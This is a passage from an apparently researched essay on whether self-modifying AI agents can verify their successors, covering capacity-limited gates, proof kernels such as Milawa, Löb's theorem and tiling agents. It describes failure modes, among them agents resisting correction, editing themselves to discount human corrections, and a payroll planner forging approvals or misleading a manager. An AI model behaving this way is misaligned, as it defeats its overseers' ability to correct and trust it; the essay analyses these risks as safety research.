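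Everitt and colleagues proved by induction that if the initial policy is optimal by this formula, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Installing a worse policy would lower the value of the action that installs it, so an optimal agent would choose another action. The result holds for modifications of any size because the agent has perfect foresight, which prevents the bad modifications that small steps are meant to prevent.

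It also has drawbacks and limits. A realistic agent resists correction when its developers have specified its goal wrongly, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns or explores. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches by following its own policy, and it doesn't rule out tampering with the agent's inputs, such as forging the bank's confirmations that payments have gone through.

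The assumption that the agent always chooses the best action matters most. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. In the worst case, the loss after *t* steps is about ε/γᵗ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor, up to the total value available. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, that total is 100. A loss of 10 that is 458 steps ahead counts as only 0.1 today, so the agent may accept a modification that causes it. The possible loss doubles about every 69 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 690. False beliefs or a slightly wrong goal also reduce value, but the loss does not grow in this way if the agent always chooses the best action given what it believes. The paper assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct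 it, so an agent under supervision may do much better.

### Small changes that add up

Small changes can add up to a large one, even if each change is limited. If a check accepts any successor that acts differently from its predecessor in at most 1% of situations, then after 100 changes the agent could act differently from the original in every situation without ever having failed the check. Comparing each successor with the original as well would reveal the drift, but someone would still have to decide which differences were improvements.

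Tools that are fairly safe separately can also cause harm in combination. A tool that reads incoming email does little damage if the agent cannot make payments, and a payment tool is fairly safe if only the payroll staff can give the agent instructions. An agent with both may pay a stranger who emails it a convincing request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats continually adding tools to an agent as a source of unintended drift. Checking every combination soon takes a lot of work, since 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

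Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a mathematical account of one way that small changes add up. Their agent learns to make predictions from examples, and it may modify five things:

- its algorithm, the procedure by which it learns;
- its representation, which determines the prediction rules it can express;
- its architecture, the way its parts connect;
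- its substrate, the machine and memory on which it runs;
- its metacognition, the procedure that selects and approves changes.

These changes matter for the theorem mainly because they affect which prediction rules the agent can reach. A different learning procedure may only change how the agent searches the same set of rules, while a richer representation enlarges the set.

Capacity measures how flexible a set of rules is. Suppose the payroll agent uses a payment's amount to predict whether the payment is a mistake. Its simplest rules set one cutoff and flag every payment on one side of it. With a second cutoff, it can flag both very small and very large payments. In Wang and colleagues' example, the rules are polynomials, and raising the degree by one allows one more cutoff. Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible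 pattern of yes and no. For polynomials of degree *d*, it is *d* + 1. With degree 9, the agent can match the labels of any ten payments of different amounts, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so matching all ten is no evidence that it will label an eleventh correctly.

Each increase in degree can look like an improvement, because the larger set of rules fits the available examples at least as well. Distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability guarantees that some number of examples, fixed in advance, will very probably bring the agent within a chosen margin of the best rule in its set, whatever distribution the examples come from. Wang and colleagues proved that the agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its modifications has a capacity below some fixed limit. This limit determines how many examples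 are enough. Without one, for any number of examples, the agent can reach rules flexible enough to fit that many labels in any pattern, so no number is enough.

Pooling the sets is essential because an agent could move through a series of sets, each with the smallest possible capacity, and still lose the guarantee. A set containing a single rule has a capacity of zero, because it can label cases in only one way, but infinitely many such sets can together contain every possible rule.

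### The two-part gate

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The capacity condition requires the successor's rules to belong to a set that the developers fixed in advance and whose capacity is at most *K*. The validation condition requires the successor's error rate on examples kept out of its training to be at least 2ε + τ lower than its predecessor's. Here ε is the largest likely gap between any rule's measured and true error rates, and τ is the real improvement that the developers demand.

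Suppose ε is two percentage points and τ is one. The old version's measured error rate could be two points too high and the successor's two points too low, so the gate accepts the successor only if its measured error rate is at least five points lower. Each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least one point. If the agent starts with an error rate of 20% and the best rule in the permitted set achieves 8%, the gate can accept at most 12 changes.

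The agent can reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes, because ε applies to every permitted rule at once. This holds only if the developers fix the set of rules and the margins before looking at the results. The guarantee also depends on the gate staying fixed, or on any edit to it preserving the same limit.

Meeting the condition can require a lot of data. Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If that factor is 1, an ε of two percentage points with 99% confidence requires about 37,000 examples for a capacity of 10 and about 260,000 for a capacity of 100. A language model's capacity is far larger. Wang and colleagues leave open how to compute a usable upper bound on capacity for real agents that change several parts at once. They note that combinations of "individually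 innocuous edits" may still have unlimited capacity.

### Harms that the theorem leaves out

Learning can still succeed when the limit is exceeded. Large neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than worst-case theory allows, and Wang and colleagues claim only that there is no longer a general guarantee.

Staying within the limit does not make a change safe either. The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, so it does not cover a new tax year with different rules or an agent whose actions affect its own data. For example, if the payroll agent blocks every payment it flags, it may never learn which of them were correct.

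The validation condition uses average error, which can hide a rare disaster. A successor that avoids 50 small mistakes a month but sends £1 million to a fraudster once a year may score better. The theorem is also about the accuracy of predictions, and an agent can use accurate predictions for a harmful goal. Reversing every answer leaves the capacity of a set of rules unchanged, so only the validation condition could detect a flipped sign, and only if the agent can't control the correct answers.

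An agent can also become harder to correct while its predictions improve. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and that edits itself repeatedly until it gives the corrections almost no weight. It still looks competent and may keep improving at its task, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Such an edit need not add capacity, so it could satisfy both conditions of the gate. The paper proposes a direct test, which measures how strongly a successor responds to a batch of corrections.

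## Checking changes by proof from a small trusted program

The two-part gate estimates error rates from examples, so it always leaves some chance of a false acceptance. A valid proof covers every input, as long as its trusted base is correct. Logicians and programmers have used proofs to build systems that start with a checker small enough for a person to read in full, then use it to approve stronger checkers. These systems are the clearest working examples of starting small, though they only check things that have exact specifications.

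### Finding a proof and checking it

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a search, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The person checking doesn't need to know how the search worked or whether it was reliable.

Theorem provers, programs that help people construct formal proofs, have relied on small trusted checkers since the 1970s. In the LCF pattern, named after a prover that Robin Milner described in 1972, an untrusted program finds a proof and a small trusted program called the kernel validates it. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains that the prover stores each theorem as a special type of object, and the programming language lets only the kernel's functions create such objects. Each function applies one rule of logic. One,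 for example, might take the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and return the theorem "B". A faulty search routine may fail to find a proof, but it cannot create a theorem that breaks the rules. The kernel of HOL Light, a prover built this way, is about 400 lines long.

The pattern works well even when the proposer is unreliable. If a language model writes 50 attempted proofs and 49 contain mistakes, the kernel rejects those 49 and only time is lost. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), the computer scientist Nada Amin argues that this is a reason to reconsider software that modifies itself, because language models can now propose changes together with proofs, and people need to trust only the kernel.

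### Milawa's eleven levels

A kernel that accepts only the simplest steps requires very long proofs. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes a way to shorten them without adding to what people must trust. Davis's prover, Milawa, starts with a simple checker called Level 1 and ends with Level 11, which can carry out whole proof strategies in a single step.

Level 1 takes up about 800 lines of a 1,700-line kernel. It treats a proof as a tree of steps, each of which names a rule, states a conclusion and includes proofs of whatever the rule requires. The checker goes through the tree and confirms that every step follows its rule. Two of the rules are:

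- **Schema:** for any statement A, "not A, or A" is a theorem.
- **Cut:** from "A or B" and "not A, or C", conclude "B or C".

Suppose someone has proved "A or B" and wants "B or A". Level 1 has no rule for swapping the two sides, so they have to introduce "not A, or A" by the schema rule and then apply the cut rule with A in place of C. Level 2 adds 26 rules, including one that makes the swap in a single step. Another regroups "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)", which takes eight steps at Level 1.

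Before the kernel will switch to a new checker, the user must prove a statement called the fidelity claim, and the current checker must accept the proof. The claim is roughly:

*For every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then there is a proof p of the same conclusion that Level 1 accepts.*

The claim requires only that p exists, so nobody has to write it out. To justify a new rule, Davis wrote a function that expands any use of the rule into Level 1 steps, then proved that the expansion is always valid and reaches the right conclusion. Level 1 checks the fidelity proof for Level 2, Level 2 checks the one for Level 3, and so on. Since every claim is stated in terms of Level 1, the standard for a theorem stays the same as the checkers change.

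Davis and Myreen measured the benefit by writing the same proof for each level. The proof is about the part of the prover that evaluates expressions, and they measured the size of each version in conses, the pairs of values that Lisp programs build their data from.

| Level | What the checker newly accepts as a step | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules of the logic | Too large to build | – |
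| 2 | Simple rules about "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Conclusions drawn from recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Splitting and tidying together | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Rewriting terms, with a record of the main steps | 171 | 1,430 |
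| 9 | Rewriting by unconditional rules, with no record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting by conditional rules, with no record | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining strategies | 27 | 163 |

Between Levels 2 and 11, the proof shrank by a factor of about 300, and the time to check it fell from nearly nine hours to under three minutes. An attempt to build the proof at Level 1 failed with more than 25 gigabytes of memory allocated.

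This is good evidence for premise 5 in one field, because each checker made it practical to verify the next. A proof of the whole prover's fidelity was too large to construct at Level 1 or Level 2. Davis therefore chose rules for each level that would shorten later proofs but were still simple enough for the current checker to verify. A single step could still require a large proof. The fidelity proof for Level 2 involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes, and the full series involves 13,563 theorems.

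Milawa does not show that an agent could plan such a series alone. Davis worked out the proofs in an established prover called ACL2 and chose the levels himself. He also had the Level 11 program before anyone had verified it, and he used it to find the proofs that the lower levels then checked. The series therefore gave people reason to trust an ability that already existed. An agent could likewise use a new module to search for a proof that the module itself is correct, as long as an older part checks the proof.

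### What people still have to trust

Davis compared having a prover verify itself to asking a person, "Do you ever lie?" He instead made every level depend on Level 1, which is simple enough for people to examine. They still had to trust that the logic was sound, that Level 1 implemented it correctly, and that the computer ran the program as written. He recommended checking the proofs on several computers of different designs, which would be less likely to share a fault.

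Davis and Myreen later replaced much of this trust with proof. They used another prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel follows the logic. They also built Jitawa, a program that runs the kernel, and proved it correct down to the machine code. Together, these proofs show that Milawa running on Jitawa never reports a false statement as proved. The work uncovered two minor bugs that careful readers of the kernel had missed, one of which let it accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to use either bug to prove a false statement.

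Their theorem allows Milawa to stop with an error message, since any computer can run out of memory, so a program that always stopped immediately would satisfy it. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running all the levels' proofs through the system, which took five days and produced no error. Similarly, a checker that accepts nothing would satisfy the fidelity claim, because it never accepts a bad proof. Developers who prove that a change is safe still need other evidence that it is useful.

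People also still have to trust HOL4, the mathematical model of the processor, the processor itself, and a short unverified program that starts Jitawa and handles input and output.

A proof about source code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates the code. Tan, Myreen and colleagues cite systematic experiments from 2011 that found flaws in every compiler tested except the verified part of CompCert. Kumar's *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016) describes a verified compiler for CakeML, a programming language based on Standard ML, and a method of building the compiler called proof-grounded bootstrapping.

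GCC's way of building itself can pass on hidden code from a tampered compiler. Kumar's method avoids this because it doesn't use an existing compiler to translate the CakeML compiler. Instead, the HOL4 prover works out by logical steps what the verified compiler produces from its own source code. This gives machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler correctly. To plant hidden code, an attacker would have to tamper with HOL4 or replace the machine code as it was exported. Rechecking the proofs in a second prover could detect tampering with HOL4, but Kumar noted that this would need better tools because the proofs were so large.

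Kumar also proposed self-verification as a benchmark for theorem provers. He verified the kernel of a prover and planned to have that kernel check the proof of its own correctness, but this was still future work in 2016. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023), in *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, later produced what they believed was the first verified runtime able to support a standard LCF-style prover. Kumar acknowledged that even a successful self-check would leave some doubt, since a broken prover might accept a bad proof about itself.

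### Amin's gated tower

Milawa can replace only its proof checker, but Amin's system lets a program change the rules of the language it is written in. This is closer to an agent that edits its own working loop.

The system is a reflective tower, a stack of interpreters. A program at the bottom runs on an interpreter at level 1, which runs on another at level 2, and so on. *lean-grey*, by namin (Amin's username), describes an earlier tower called Black, in which a program can edit the interpreter above it as ordinary data. The tower has no top, but the computer creates each level only when a program needs it. Programs that can edit their interpreters are hard to reason about. If a program can redefine "+" while it runs, nobody can assume that 1 + 2 will still be 3 on the next line.

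Amin's solution is to require a proof for every change. The system being modified, here the tower, is called the substrate. A proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, submits a change and a proof. A gate admits the change only if the proof is valid and establishes what the gate's policy requires. In Amin's main example, the policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, and the kernel of Lean, a widely used theorem prover, checks the proofs.

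The change that the gate admits affects how the tower's language handles a number used as a function. In this language, (+ 1 2) applies + to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) applies 2 to 3 and 4, which has no result under the original rules because 2 is not a function. The change makes applying a number mean multiplying by it, so (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

namin, in *lean-emerald*, a version of the system in about 3,600 lines, gives the exact condition: whenever the old rule for applying functions gives a result, the new rule must give the same one. The change meets it for a simple reason. If the first item in an expression is not a number, the new rule hands the expression to the old rule, so the result is the same. If the first item is a number, the old rule gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve.

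The refused change would double every numerical result, turning (+ 1 2) from 3 into 6. This one counterexample shows that no valid proof can exist. For comparison, namin also ran the system with a gate that accepts everything. After both changes, (2 3 4) gave 48 and (+ 1 2) gave 6.

The code also includes a proof that the tower remains a conservative extension of the original after any number of admitted changes. Differences cannot accumulate because each change must leave existing results exactly the same, whereas a limit of 1% on each change would allow drift. A related theorem extends the guarantee from single function calls to whole programs, provided that the programs do not modify the tower.

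A conservative extension can still be dangerous, because the condition protects the old version's results but not its refusals. Suppose the payroll agent's payment function stops with an error if a payment has no approval. A new version that makes the payment instead would pass namin's condition, because the old version gave no result to preserve. To prevent this, the developers would have to treat each refusal as a result that the successor must preserve. The condition also blocks useful corrections. If the old calculator drops half-pennies that it should round up, a corrected calculator would give different answers, so the gate would reject it.

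Programs can also change the gate. The policy for changes to the bottom level is data at level 1, and an edit to it has to pass another gate, whose policy is data at level 2, so no gate checks its own replacement. With this arrangement, the payroll agent's fifth change would go through a gate that the change does not alter. But somebody must still decide what the higher gate should require of a lower one. If its policy required only that the new gate run without crashing, the agent could install a gate that accepts everything. Lean's kernel also stays outside the tower, where the program cannot change it.

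### Shorter proofs and new theorems

Milawa's Level 11 accepts much shorter proofs than Level 1, but it can prove only statements that also have a Level 1 proof. Some of those Level 1 proofs may be too long for any computer to write out. Even so, people who trust Level 1 don't have to accept any new kind of reasoning to use Level 11.

A successor that can prove new theorems needs a different justification. Another program from Amin's project, *climber*, illustrates this. It starts with a weak logic and lets a language model propose new axioms, statements that the logic accepts without proof. One such axiom is Peirce's law: if "if p then q" implies p, then p is true. The law holds whether p and q are true or false, but the starting logic can't prove it.

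The demonstration of this uses a third truth value, ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true. "If a then b" has the value 1 when a is no greater than b, and otherwise has the value of b. Under these rules, everything the starting logic can prove has the value 1. Now let p be ½ and q be 0:

- "If p then q" has the value 0, because ½ is greater than 0.
- "If (if p then q) then p" has the value 1, because 0 is less than ½.
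- The whole law therefore has the value ½, because 1 is greater than ½.

The starting logic cannot prove the law, because the law does not always have the value 1. The gate still admits it, because the proposer supplies a Lean proof that the law is true under the ordinary meanings of "true" and "false". The extended logic can prove more than the starting logic, and a further theorem guarantees that it still proves only true statements.

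In Milawa, the old checker could approve the new one. In *climber*, Lean had to check the change because the starting logic was too weak to justify the new axiom. The program also lets the logic adopt the principle that whatever the starting logic proves is true. The stronger logic can then prove that the starting logic is consistent, which the starting logic cannot prove.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) also needed additional strength to justify a principle they built into HOL4, which has the form "if a statement is provable, then it is true." They had to assume that there is a large cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. An agent can therefore follow Milawa's example if its successor only works faster, but if the successor reasons in new ways, Löb's theorem means the agent needs a stronger system to check it or an extra assumption.

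### How far proof reaches in an AI agent

Kumar divides the question of whether a system will behave correctly into whether the proof is valid and whether people proved the right thing. LCF-style kernels and Milawa's levels mainly address validity. For an AI agent, it is usually harder to know what to prove.

Suppose the payroll company wants its new planner never to issue a payment without approval. The developers write this specification: whenever the agent calls the bank's payment function, the approvals database must already contain an entry with that payment's number. The agent proves that the new planner satisfies it. The planner could still do any of the following:

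- It could write the approval entry itself.
- It could wait until a manager approves a payment of £150, then change the amount to £15,000.
- It could give the manager a misleading summary and get a genuine approval for a payment to a fraudster.

The developers can fix the first two problems by requiring the manager's digital signature on the exact amount and recipient. The third problem depends on what the manager understood, and nobody has an exact definition of that. A more powerful proof checker would not help, because the specification itself differs from what the company intended.

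A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the program. The developers may assume that the bank pays once for each call to its payment function. If the bank's server sometimes repeats a payment after a lost connection, the proof is still valid but the company pays twice. The developers also assume that the hardware works correctly. As Davis pointed out, even a well-built computer will malfunction after a power surge or physical tampering, so formal verification can show only that the program is properly written.

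Proof is most practical for the agent's ordinary code, such as the calculator, the proof checker and the part of the scaffold that controls access to the bank. The language model is much harder to verify because no programmer wrote a specification for each of its billions of weights.

Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks. Suppose the agent has a small network that flags suspicious payments. Researchers might prove that changing a payment of £500 by less than £1 never changes the network's verdict. One method calculates lower and upper limits for each unit's value over that range of amounts. The calculation is quick but loses information. For example, if *x* is between 1 and 2, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a method that treats the two appearances of *x* as unrelated can conclude only that the answer is between −1 and 1. After many layers, the ranges may be too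 wide to prove anything.

Exact methods avoid this by working out which units can be switched on or off together. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good tools rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units. In 2025 and 2026, these methods still worked mainly for narrow properties of networks far smaller than a leading language model.

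Other work from the same period leaves the language model unverified and checks what it proposes. In *climber*, a version of Anthropic's model Claude proposes an axiom and a proof. If Lean rejects them, the program sends Claude the error message and lets it try once more. This check makes Claude's mistakes harmless in a system that outputs only logic. The payroll agent also sends emails and moves money, so its gate would need specifications for those actions too.

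### Guaranteed-safe AI

The guaranteed-safe AI programme tries to extend this approach to systems that act in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Omohundro, whose scaffolding strategy relied on similar proofs, was one of the co-authors. They proposed three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
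- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. For the payroll agent, the world model might include how often managers make mistakes, how the bank handles lost connections and how often computers fail. The specification might require the chance of an unauthorised payment in any year to be less than 1 in 10,000. The verifier would then check a proof that a proposed planner stays within this limit. The programme thus responds to the gaps between a proof and the real world by writing down the assumptions about the world so that people can inspect them too.

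The main objection is that nobody can model enough of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that people lack the detailed models and measurements needed to turn them into strong guarantees about the physical world. If the world model omits a fault in the bank's software that causes an unauthorised payment in one year out of 100, the payroll company's real risk is at least 100 times what the proof allows.

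Supporters can respond that a world model can allow a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the guarantee holds as long as reality stays within that range. For example, the model might cover every case in which the bank repeats no more than one payment in 1,000. But a wider range makes it harder to prove that any useful system is safe. If the range includes managers approving any payment at any time, however fraudulent, then no planner that pays on a manager's approval can meet the specification, and the gate would reject every useful planner.

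If writing the world model is too large a task for people and an AI system does it instead, people still have to check its description of managers, banks and fraudsters, which may be harder to judge than the planner itself. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the description, but not that the description is accurate.

Developers can sometimes avoid this by redesigning the agent's surroundings so that a smaller world model is enough. Suppose the bank rejects every payment that lacks a signature from a device that only the manager can use. The developers then need to verify only the bank's signature check and the device to rule out unsigned payments. That guarantee would survive even a complete rewrite of the planner, as long as the agent could not alter the signature check or the device. But a manager misled by the agent's summary could still sign a fraudulent payment.

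## Whether an agent can prove its successor's reasoning sound

A signature check at the bank limits what a new planner can do, but developers cannot put every consequence of a successor's reasoning behind such a check. For the rest, the agent needs premise 2, a justified trust in conclusions that its earlier version could not have reached. Milawa's users get this trust easily because they accept any statement that has a Level 1 proof, even if nobody writes the proof out. An agent that has to justify its successor by its own proofs cannot so easily accept a statement because a proof of it exists.

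An agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent able to do so would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore needs a general statement such as "whatever this successor does will be safe". Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this kind of reasoning with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it would look for winning moves. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act only on formal proofs, but they considered proof the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

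### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a theory can express statements about its own proofs, because proofs are strings of symbols and numbers can encode them. Write Prov(A) for "T has a proof of A". Anyone who trusts T believes that Prov(A) → A, meaning that if T has a proof of A, then A is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this T itself can prove:

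*If T ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then T ⊢ A.*

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then Prov(A) → A is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent. A theory that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

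The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. S is equivalent to "if S has a proof in T, then A".

1. Suppose S has a proof. T can confirm any particular proof, so T also proves that S has one.
2. From S and the fact that S has a proof, T can derive A. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S has a proof, then A has a proof".
3. Now suppose that T also proves "if A has a proof, then A is true". Together with step 2, this gives "if S has a proof, then A is true". That statement is equivalent to S, so T has just proved S.
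4. T can confirm that S has a proof, and with S this yields A.

### How the theorem blocks approval

Suppose the payroll agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to install a successor with a faster planner that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can prove:

*For every action b, if the successor takes b, then T has a proof that b is safe.*

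To approve the successor, it needs:

*For every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.*

The missing step is "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this for every action would also prove every action safe, including sending the whole payroll to a stranger. A theory that doesn't prove unsafe actions safe therefore cannot prove this step. The agent could avoid needing it by proving in advance that each action the successor might take is safe, but then the successor would have nothing to work out for itself.

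*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. An agent may be unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites. It can use its own proofs one at a time but lacks a general guarantee about proofs it has not seen.

The same gap can affect an agent's memory. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a set of notes from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook and finds it there a week later. The agent can conclude that it must have proved the statement, but not that the statement is true. It has to prove the statement again unless its designers add a rule for such cases.

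### Three generations with weaker and weaker theories

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ plus the same principle about T₁. The payroll agent's first version reasons in T₂.

The effect appears in two simple programs. Program P₀ searches through all proofs in T₀ and deletes the payroll records if it finds a contradiction. P₁ does the same for T₁. Each program is harmless if its theory is consistent.

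| Version | Theory | Programs it can prove harmless | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | P₀ and P₁ | One that acts on proofs in T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | P₀ | One that acts on proofs in T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | Neither | None that acts on proofs in T₀ or anything stronger |

The third version can still do the payroll, because calculating wages does not depend on the consistency of arithmetic. But it cannot approve a fourth version that reasons as well as it does, so self-modification stops unless people intervene or the agent accepts an even weaker theory.

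Starting with a stronger theory postpones the problem. With T₅₀, the agent could make 50 such changes before it reached T₀. The developers would have to accept all 50 added principles at the start, though someone who believes that arithmetic is sound has little reason to doubt the later ones. This approach is acceptable for a short series of changes, but it rules out an unlimited one. It also means that no successor reasons in a stronger theory than its predecessor, even if it finds proofs much faster.

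### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for an agent that requires a proof before it modifies itself. Its initial program contains a proof searcher, a formal utility function and axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its surroundings. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after the searcher finds a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

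The proof must show that switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than keeping the current program, which might find a better rewrite later. Proving that the new program is better than the old one is therefore not enough. Suppose the payroll agent finds a sorting routine that saves one second a day but takes an hour to install. The agent must prove that the time saved outweighs the hour, and that waiting for a better routine would not have higher expected utility.

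A Gödel machine could conceivably prove that a new sorting routine is an improvement, since the routine returns the same lists and everything else stays the same. The Löbian obstacle returns when a rewrite's value depends on what the successor will later prove. If the machine installs a better proof searcher, much of the benefit lies in future rewrites, and the only guarantee is that each of them will come with a proof. To count those rewrites as improvements, the machine has to assume that proofs from its axioms lead to true conclusions. The axioms also have to be true of the world, so a Gödel machine running a payroll would need an accurate formal description of banks and managers.

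Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every improvement that has a proof by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list every real improvement. A change might improve on an old program that runs forever without giving an answer, and no finite amount of watching can confirm that the old program will never answer. This limits progress more than it limits safety, and an agent that starts small can still progress while missing many improvements if enough others have proofs.

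### A successor that may think but not act

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with a more modest case, in which a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems and both reason in the same theory. The assistant reports a proof of A, a statement that would permit the machine to act. The machine can conclude only that A has a proof, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. In a variant, the machine has a short argument that a proof exists, but the proof is too long for any computer to write out.

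The obvious remedy is to change the rules for action so that whenever proving A permits an action, proving "A has a proof" permits it too. This covers both cases, but not all similar ones. For example, the machine might be able to prove "A is true or A has a proof" but neither half alone, and the amended rule would then not let it act.

Weaver's solution adds a symbol □ to the theory. □A means that A is assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms allow the step from A to □A but not from □A to A. They also require a logic for statements containing □ that does not assume each statement is either true or false. The extended theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds what he calls the box rule, under which □A permits any action that A permits.

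The machine can now handle the awkward case. From "A is true or A has a proof", it derives "□A or □A", which is equivalent to □A (A has a proof), so it may act without ever inferring that A is true. The designers put the trust in the rule for action, and Löb's theorem does not apply to that rule.

The designers still need a reason to think the rule is safe. Weaver proved that if all the axioms of the original theory are true and A is a false statement of arithmetic, the extended theory never proves □A, □□A, or A preceded by any longer string of boxes. It is not enough for the original theory to be consistent. Ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent theory, yet its extended version proves □(0 = 1).

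This works only when the first machine decides what to do with each result. Weaver suggested letting an agent rewrite only certain parts of its source code, so that the new part can reason but cannot take actions. The payroll agent could replace its proof searcher, because the old scaffold would still decide which payments to make. It could not replace its planner, whose output determines what the agent does. The restriction suits the early steps of starting small but rules out the later ones.

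### Successors that act

An agent with permission to act on one theorem needs a further proof before it may create a second agent that will act on theorems of its own. It must prove in advance that whatever the second agent does will achieve the goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent design "tiles" if it can approve a successor much like itself, which can approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. Weaver reports that they found two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can prove that activating the next is justified, and none has reasoning power below a level fixed at the start. He called the constructions clever but thought they had a nonstandard flavour that was probably unavoidable.

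His own construction shows what "nonstandard" means here. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that κ₁ boxes precede the statement that the goal is achieved. Its successor needs a proof with one fewer box, so κ₂ = κ₁ − 1. When the first agent reasons about the successor's proofs, it can conclude only that what they establish is assertible, which adds one box and gives the κ₁ boxes it needs. The same argument lets the successor activate a third agent with κ₃ boxes, and so on.

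If κ₁ were 3, the series would end after three steps, like the theories T₂, T₁ and T₀. Weaver avoids this by leaving the numbers unspecified and requiring only that each be one greater than the next. No series of ordinary whole numbers descends forever, but the infinite set of axioms is still consistent, because a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, and a large enough starting number satisfies any finite number of them. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. This makes the series endless, but each agent must replace the plain statement "this action will achieve the goal" with a weaker one that has an indefinite number of boxes.

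The MIRI constructions also have drawbacks. According to the workshop notes, an agent using the best known of them, Marcello's waterfall, can trust its children but not an exact copy of itself, so it must modify itself at every step for its earlier version to keep trusting it. If it doesn't, a strong safety requirement may lead it to shut itself down, because it cannot prove that it will be safe tomorrow. An agent using another construction, model polymorphism, can trust an exact copy of itself for only some of its goals. It can rely on the copy's future decisions but not on the decision both face now, even if the copy has already done the calculation.

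Too much trust causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the payroll agent has to file a tax return but has no deadline. Each day's version files it unless it can prove that a later version will. Today's version fully trusts its successors' proofs. It knows that tomorrow's version will either file the return or prove that a later one will, so it concludes that a later version will file it, and waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the return is never filed, even though each version proved that it would be.

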